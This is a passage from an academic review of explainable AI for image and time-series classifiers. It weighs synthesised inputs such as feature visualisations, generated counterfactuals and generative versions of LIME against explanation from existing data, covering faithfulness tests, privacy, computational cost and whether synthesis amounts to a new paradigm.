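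The interventional version chooses this value without regard to the other features. This tests the model directly but may involve impossible inputs, such as a toddler two metres tall. The observational version chooses values that usually accompany the known features. Its inputs are more realistic, but it can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The observational version assigned importance to body mass index, which was not an input to the model but correlates with some of the inputs.

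They argue that the right version depends on whether the purpose is to explain the model or the data. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by importance and set the top ones to average values. This reduced the predicted risk of default far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one, so the interventional ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. In another experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that vary together.

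The choice of prior similarly affects a synthesised input. An auditor looking for hidden flaws needs an input like $(3, 1)$ in the two-weight example, which is true to the model. A doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from a classifier may prefer one like $(0.03, 1)$, which is true to the data. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI call for being true to the model, which is an argument against relying only on strong priors.

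In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) deliberately make counterfactuals without a classifier. Their method compares two collections of medical images, such as images of healthy people and images of patients, and learns which characteristics the collections share and which distinguish them. It then makes a counterfactual by swapping only the distinguishing characteristics. He and Gori see it as an advantage that a classifier's biases have less effect on the result, but an auditor is trying to find those biases.

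### What an extreme image can't reveal

Even if the prior caused no distortion, a unit's most extreme responses might reveal little about the rest of its behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for neural networks in general, seeing the inputs with a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, doesn't guarantee good predictions for other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. These two examples don't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

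The two-weight unit shows why. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1. A unit with weights $(3, 1)$ has its highest activation, 4, at $(1, 1)$ and its lowest, 0, at $(0, 0)$. A unit with weights $(1, 3)$ has the same extremes at the same inputs. But for the input $(1, 0)$, the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 1.

This result concerns the worst case, so a method without a guarantee can still be informative. In Borowski's experiments, synthetic images did help people predict activations. The result is also not a reason to prefer real examples if they too show only a unit's extremes.

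Geirhos and colleagues also found that anyone able to modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They therefore consider visualisations unreliable for auditing a network that someone else trained.

### Do networks process synthetic images like photographs?

In an unmodified network, an image synthesised for the "cat" output should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, at least in the layers that detect parts and objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images synthesised for GoogLeNet's outputs by the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they measured how closely the activations for a synthetic image matched those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs from the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between two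 from different classes.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They recommend using such images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods, including real examples.

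They acknowledge that passing this test wouldn't prove that an image is trustworthy. A generator that drew an ordinary cat without using the network would pass easily. The test can therefore detect images that are too unnatural, but not a prior that is too strong.

Images from modern generators seem to affect classifiers much as photographs do. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of 50 classes with Stable Diffusion XL and ran them through four classifiers. The output for the correct class was usually slightly more active for generated pictures than for photographs, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes. The experiment measured only the outputs, so it doesn't show whether earlier layers responded similarly.

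### Changing the generator

One remedy is to repeat the search with another generator. A feature that appears with only one of them may well come from that generator. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence about the network, because different generators often learn from similar data. In the two-weight example, a second prior with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.01 would give $(0.06, 1)$, and the first feature would still be almost invisible.

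*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) compared two generators on the same classifiers: GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, the diffusion method designed for tissue slides. Both produced counterfactuals for brain scans and photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled healthy. The researchers then measured how much the images in each set differed from one another.

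The GAN's counterfactuals were much more alike than the original images, which suggests that it had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture. The diffusion model's counterfactuals were also unusually alike for skin lesions, but for brain scans they varied more than the originals. Both methods used the same classifier and scans, so the methods must have caused this difference. However, the researchers trained both on small datasets with default settings, and better-fitted generators might distort the images less. Kelly and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers' reliance on shortcuts may have made the GAN's problem worse.

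Their own method avoids generators. For each image that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar image labelled diseased and identifies the pixels that led to that label. It then shifts the values in a small area of the healthy image towards those pixels' values until the label changes. One version changed the label of 85% of the brain scans, and its altered images were much closer to the originals than either generator's were.

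But adversarial examples are also close to the original, and this method does not require a realistic result. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate a disease. The method also depends on existing data again, since it can use only pixel values from its reference images. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) avoids the biases of image generation differently. It edits an image's internal representation without turning the result back into an image.

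### Changing the network

Researchers can also keep the generator and change the network. Nguyen and colleagues did this to find out whether their pictures showed what the neurons respond to or what the prior favours. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They altered the copies by cutting each image into quarters and rearranging them for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third.

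The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, but its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. A strong prior therefore doesn't always hide unusual features. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and each alteration affected every image in a class. A rare feature that matters to only one neuron could be much easier to miss.

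In another experiment, the network caused what had looked like a fault of the generator. Pictures generated for "school bus" often showed only part of a bus, as did most of the training photographs. Only 2% of those photographs showed the standard view of a whole bus. When Nguyen and colleagues put that 2% in a separate class and trained a new network, the pictures generated for that class showed whole buses.

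The most extreme change is to use an untrained network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies a check of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues developed for saliency maps. The check replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares each new map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network has learned. The same comparison would work for synthesised images, but passing it proves little. In the two-weight example, random weights of $(1, -2)$ would give $(0.01, -2)$, which is clearly different from $(0.03, 1)$. The method would therefore pass even though it hides the first feature.

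Another test is whether a counterfactual also changes the decision of a second network trained to imitate the first. A counterfactual that exploits a quirk of one network's weights should fail this test. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, which compared four counterfactual methods that used the same type of diffusion model. In one experiment, they trained a smile classifier on photographs in which a copyright tag tended to appear with one of the two classes. They then trained a copy to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and tested the counterfactuals on the copy.

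They also measured how useful the counterfactuals were for repairing the classifier. A program that knew the correct labels played the part of a human user, and the researchers retrained the classifier with its corrections:

| Method | Counterfactuals that also worked on the copy | Classifier's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 14.8% | 8.3% |
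| SCE | 100% | 69.6% |

Most of the counterfactuals from DiME and FastDiME failed on the copy, so using a diffusion model evidently doesn't rule out adversarial examples. SCE, the researchers' own method, searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. This may give it an advantage on the first measure, because the test also uses an imitation. The repair results are better evidence, although a real user would make mistakes that the program did not.

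Removing the generator, a diffusion model, from SCE made its explanations worse in a test on artificial pictures of squares. The share of counterfactuals that worked on the copy fell from 96% to 41%, and the share of errors removed fell from 93% to 33%.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also uses a retrained copy, as a practical substitute for three conditions of faithfulness that researchers can't check directly. The counterfactual must be realistic, similar images must also receive the new class, and the change must follow the direction to which the classifier is locally most sensitive. These conditions can conflict. In the two-weight example, the most sensitive direction is $(3, 1)$ and the realistic one is $(0.03, 1)$. The cosine between them is 0.34, where 1 would mean the same direction. A retrained copy wouldn't reveal this conflict,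 because $(0.03, 1)$ raises the activation in the original and would probably do so in the copy too.

### Testing explanations on fresh samples

CoSy, the framework of Kopf and colleagues, is the test on which LINE scored 0.97. It has a text-to-image model draw a written description of a neuron, then compares the neuron's activations for these pictures with those for ordinary photographs. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the activations for the photographs and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those for the generated pictures, the two scores are

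$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}.$$

AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. MAD is the difference between the average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the photographs' activations, $s_a$. If the photographs produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 and the generated pictures produce 2.5 and 4, the generated picture activates the neuron more in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. MAD is $(3.25 - 2)/1 = 1.25$.

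Kopf and colleagues first tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the class names. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four classifiers, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. So CoSy can separate correct descriptions from wrong ones when the difference is large and the generator can produce images of the class.

Testing a neuron's description with generated images is less reliable when the description is hard to draw. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas", and its descriptions scored close to chance for many neurons inside the networks. Kopf and colleagues think the text-to-image model probably contributed to these low scores, though they also consider such phrases too vague to be good explanations. They found that two generators both produced pictures similar to real photographs for ImageNet classes, but these classes are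 mostly easy to draw.

Newly generated images are not independent evidence if the method being tested also relied on generated images. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE with CoSy, although LINE selects its descriptions by nearly the same procedure as CoSy. This similarity may help explain why LINE did not always keep its lead when they tested it with real photographs.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, measured how much such a match can affect the results. GRAIL explains predictions from time series such as heartbeat recordings. To find out how much a section of the recording matters, it replaces the section with a plausible generated one. The researchers scored GRAIL and older methods by whether the sections they ranked as important really affected the prediction when replaced. One test used generated replacements, and the other used cruder ones that don't have to look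 natural. A score of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly:

| Method | Artificial data, generated | Artificial data, crude | Heartbeats, generated | Heartbeats, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| WindowSHAP | −0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

On both kinds of data, GRAIL scored better than WindowSHAP on the test with generated replacements and worse on the test with crude ones. Each method therefore did better on the test that replaced sections in a way similar to its own.

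A high score didn't show that the generator was good either. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often real values fell within the ranges that GRAIL's generator predicted, and found the ranges least reliable for the kinds of data on which GRAIL's explanations scored best. They also warn that a more powerful generator can raise the score while making the two tests less distinct. It is therefore safer to judge the generator directly and to test its explanations with a different kind of replacement.

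### Confirming on real inputs

The most convincing check for a feature in a synthesised image is to look for its effect on real inputs. For example, if the grass in a generated picture came only from the generator, removing grass from real photographs should hardly change the activation. DiG-IN's pictures suggested that CLIP mislabels stone bridges, and ordinary photographs confirmed it. SNAFUE similarly searches for existing images that have the same effect as a synthetic patch.

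This check can't help with a feature that the generator has left out, because the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Ordinary data may not reveal the feature either. In the two-weight example, $x_1$ would rarely exceed 0.3 even in a sample of 1,000 natural inputs, so it would rarely add more than 0.9 to the activation. Setting $x_1$ to 1 in a real input would add about 3 and expose the unit's sensitivity, but the researcher would first have to think of trying it. A search with a weaker or differently shaped prior might give the researcher that idea, even if the picture it produced were too unnatural to serve as an explanation.

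## Should synthesis replace explanation from existing data?

Some researchers present their methods as a new paradigm for explainable AI. Whether synthesis counts as one depends on what a paradigm is. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) follow the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used the word for achievements that a whole scientific community recognises and that provide its model problems and solutions for a time. Meske and colleagues also start from Kuhn but adopt a looser usage from research on human-computer interaction, where a paradigm is a perspective that makes certain questions central and shapes how people design and evaluate systems. Such paradigms can coexist, even within one system, and a new one can arise without new techniques if a neglected concern becomes the main one.

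By the looser definition, new tools alone are not enough for a new paradigm. Meske and colleagues classify explanations by their purpose. An explanation that helps a developer or auditor check how a model computed its output belongs to ordinary XAI, even if a generative model produced it. Most synthesised inputs serve that purpose, so by this criterion they are new tools within an existing paradigm.

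Madsen and colleagues use a different criterion, which is what researchers believe makes an explanation faithful. One existing paradigm holds that only networks designed to be explained can be explained, and the other holds that people can also explain a finished network from outside. Images that maximise a neuron's activation belong to the second. Madsen and colleagues dismiss these images as useless for identifying what a neuron does, citing Borowski's experiments among others. That is too strong, because the synthetic images in Borowski's experiments did help people, though less than photographs did. The new paradigms that Madsen and colleagues propose all change how the network learns, which synthesis rarely does.

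### What mattered and what would matter

The best argument for a paradigm change is that a synthesised input can show what would matter if it were present, while an attribution map shows what mattered in an existing input. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) treats this distinction as basic, separating methods that find associations between inputs and outputs from those that manipulate a network's internal mechanisms and those that explore what-if alternatives. But it lists generated images under a different heading, as one way of presenting an explanation.

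The survey is right to distinguish the question from the tool. Researchers can answer a what-if question without a generator, for example by using Wachter's loan counterfactuals or covering part of a photograph. They can also use a generator to help answer the older question, as in POMELO, described below.

A new paradigm would probably need new standards of success, but so far researchers have mostly judged synthesis by existing ones. People try to predict a channel's response from synthetic images or from photographs, and both are scored the same way. In the 2024 trojan competition, a method that produced only words tied for first place with one that synthesised patches. A more distinctive standard would be to predict how a network responds to combinations that no dataset contains, such as a bee beside a traffic light. Individual studies have made such predictions, but the field has no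 common test for them.

### Explaining a network without its data

The most practical argument for synthesis is that it can help explain networks whose training data are private or lost. Someone who has only the network can't look for its top-activating photographs. Borycki and colleagues designed ProDG for this situation and claim that it guarantees privacy.

This argument is partly sound. A method that uses real prototypes shows parts of its dataset to every user, which in a hospital could mean showing one patient's scan to another. A generated prototype avoids that direct disclosure, but this is an advantage only over methods that search or display a dataset. Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM can explain a prediction using only the network and the input image, as Borycki and colleagues acknowledge.

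ProDG is "data-free" only for its user, since its generator, FLUX, was trained on images. Borycki and colleagues tested ProDG on ImageNet and on public collections of birds, dogs and cars, all of which FLUX can presumably draw well. They acknowledge that the method may fail on concepts FLUX has never seen and that a specialised field would need its own generator. A generator for retinal scans would have to be trained on retinal scans, the kind of data the method was meant to do without. Another hospital might supply them, or the owner of the data might train a generator and share only that. Either arrangement could be useful but would still depend on somebody's private data.

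Sharing a generator doesn't guarantee privacy either. Generators can memorise some of their training images and reproduce them almost unchanged, and the risk is probably greater for a small collection, such as scans of a rare disease. The network under study can also reveal information. If each class in a face-recognition network is one person, a more faithful image of what the network has learned about a class may look more like that person, making the explanation better but less private. A guarantee would at least require comparing the generated images with the private originals. Borycki and colleagues report no such test and no experiments on medical or financial data, so the privacy claim remains unproven.

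Some methods that use synthesis need more data than the methods they replace. LIME can explain a network's output for one photograph without using any others, but its generative extension, POMELO, needs the network's training data or a similar dataset.

### Generated neighbours of a real photograph

Synthesis is too old to be a recent revolution. *EXP-CAM* (2025) cites a 2007 article called "Neural network explanation using inversion", published two years before the report usually credited with activation maximisation. Inversion means working backwards from an output to inputs that produce it. Synthesis could still be a paradigm in the looser sense, which can form around old techniques. A more serious difficulty with proposing that it replace existing data is that many methods combine existing and synthesised inputs so closely that it is unclear what replacing one with the other would mean.

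*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) starts from a weakness in LIME, which makes many copies of a photograph with random segments blacked out and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. The classifier has probably never seen a face with black patches, so the weights may partly describe its reaction to the patches. In the paper's study of a hair-colour classifier, blacking out segments biased the outputs towards "black hair".

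POMELO replaces the damaged copies with realistic variations of the whole photograph. One version uses a normalising flow, a generator that is an invertible network, like the classifier that Sixt and colleagues studied. The program turns the photograph into a code $z$, draws a random code $z^{*}$ and mixes the two:

$$\tilde z = (1-\lambda)\odot z + \lambda\odot z^{*}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the code has its own random mixing factor in $\lambda$, averaging 0.5. Turning $\tilde z$ back into an image gives a neighbour, a face that partly resembles the original.

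Every segment of the neighbour may have changed a little, so LIME's division into present and missing segments no longer works. POMELO instead measures how much of each segment $s_i$ has survived:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{d(x[s_i],\,\tilde x[s_i])}{\max_v d(x[s_i],\,v)}.$$

Here $d$ is the sum of absolute pixel differences, and the denominator is the largest difference possible for that segment. Suppose a segment has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first changes to 0.4. The difference is 0.2 and the largest possible difference is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, so $r_i$ is about 0.86. POMELO then fits a weighted sum to these values, as LIME does, and marks the important segments on the original photograph.

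POMELO shows the reader an existing photograph, so it is a dataset-based method by the test in the first section. However, its importance scores come from the classifier's responses to synthesised images. SNAFUE instead synthesises patches and uses them to find existing pictures.

Ademi and colleagues measured how far each kind of altered image lay from ordinary training photographs, using the internal activations of a network trained on faces. Lower scores mean more typical images:

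| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered faces | 413 |
| POMELO with a normalising flow | 398 |
| POMELO with a diffusion model | 415 |
| Segments filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments greyed out | 611 |
| Small photographs from CIFAR-10, an unrelated collection | 640 |
| Segments blacked out | 717 |

The blacked-out faces were less typical than photographs from an unrelated collection, which is good evidence that the problem is real. Filling each segment with its average colour nearly solved the problem without a generator, but it struck a poor balance between staying close to the original and producing varied responses from the classifier.

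POMELO's explanations, especially those made with the flow, also overlapped more with outlines people had drawn. This shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond person has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, so the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations. But, as with observational Shapley values, the explanation would highlight both even if the classifier used only the hair. Ademi and colleagues describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together.

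### Time, equipment and skill

Ademi and colleagues found that making 1,000 altered copies took about 2 seconds with LIME's usual methods, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model, on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The generators ran on a graphics processor, while LIME ran on a 24-core CPU. These times don't include training the generators. Unlike LIME, POMELO doesn't slow down as the number of segments grows, and it can reuse the same altered copies when the image is divided into segments differently.

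The difference in computation is larger for methods that explain a whole network. ProDG's 15,000 training rounds require at least 240,000 generated pictures if each round uses one batch of 16. Borycki and colleagues ran it on a specialised processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. After training, explaining a photograph requires only a few new pictures. One pass over an existing dataset ranks its images for every channel, and running a classifier takes much less computation than running a text-to-image model.

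EPO would need about 23 days on one graphics processor to cover 10,000 neurons in a language model, even with only one run per neuron. This computing time is acceptable for studying a suspicious neuron or an important decision, but it makes synthesis a poor choice for a first look at a large network.

The skill needed to use a method is harder to measure. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Nine were unsure how to set the method's parameters. Synthesis makes this harder, because the user must also choose a generator and decide how strongly it should influence the result. Even Ademi and colleagues found that a full search for POMELO's settings would take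 too much computation, so they chose them by hand after inspecting the generated faces. A hospital or bank without machine learning specialists would struggle to do the same.

### Foundations before methods

The survey is part of a wider argument that explainability research has too many methods and too little agreement on what they should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% mainly proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

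They recommend that papers meet five conditions: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with the intended users. They don't apply this criticism to research that studies networks purely for scientific understanding, so some feature visualisation would be exempt.

Synthesis methods vary in how well they meet these conditions. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactuals for having a clear goal, which is to find the smallest change that alters a decision. That goal works for a loan application, but a counterfactual photograph must also be realistic, and the generator largely determines what counts as realistic. Methods that generate "concepts" do worse. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise the field for not defining the word, and what RLPO outputs as a concept depends on an arbitrary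 threshold.

Synthesis is best suited to the condition about refutable claims. For example, ordinary photographs could have refuted Tagade and Rumbelow's prediction about mortarboards. Attractive pictures without such a prediction would fail this condition, and the checklist warns against using visualisation as validation. Evaluation with the intended users is mostly missing. Dermatologists and pathologists have described generated images, but that doesn't show whether the images improve anyone's decisions.

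One objection is that deep learning also progressed through methods developed before the theory behind them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success, while explainability has none. In a blog post about the paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) hopes for an equivalent of the ImageNet challenge and asks whether explanation tools let anyone do something that would otherwise be hard. Finding secret trojans, as in the 2024 competition, comes close to such a measure. The task is artificial, but it is a better basis for choosing between synthesis and existing data than a debate about paradigms.

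### Rejecting explanations for end users

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining finished networks. They present this as a dilemma. An explanation uses a second, simpler model to represent the network. If the second model is incomplete or inaccurate, people need a third to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. If it is complete and accurate, the network was never a black box.

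Partial explanations can be useful despite this dilemma. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can check it by walking down a street and don't need a second map to explain the first. The dilemma also applies to some synthesis methods more than others. POMELO fits a simpler model to the classifier, whereas activation maximisation and counterfactuals run the original network on a new input, and anyone with access to the network can check its response. The generator is a second opaque model, so users may not know why it produced a particular image, but they can still test whether the image changes the network's output.

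The practical evidence is more worrying. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. They also cite research in which people trusted meaningless explanations about as much as genuine ones. A realistic counterfactual of a patient's own retina might be more persuasive than a heatmap, so we can't assume it would make doctors more careful.

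Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify and certify what AI systems do, instead of giving users explanations, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They still see a use for analysing networks to help developers find and correct errors. Their argument therefore counts against showing a patient a generated image of a retina for reassurance, but not against using generated images to find out that a classifier relies on eyeliner. Synthesised inputs could also help with certification, because experts need difficult cases to test a system on, and existing data may not contain them.
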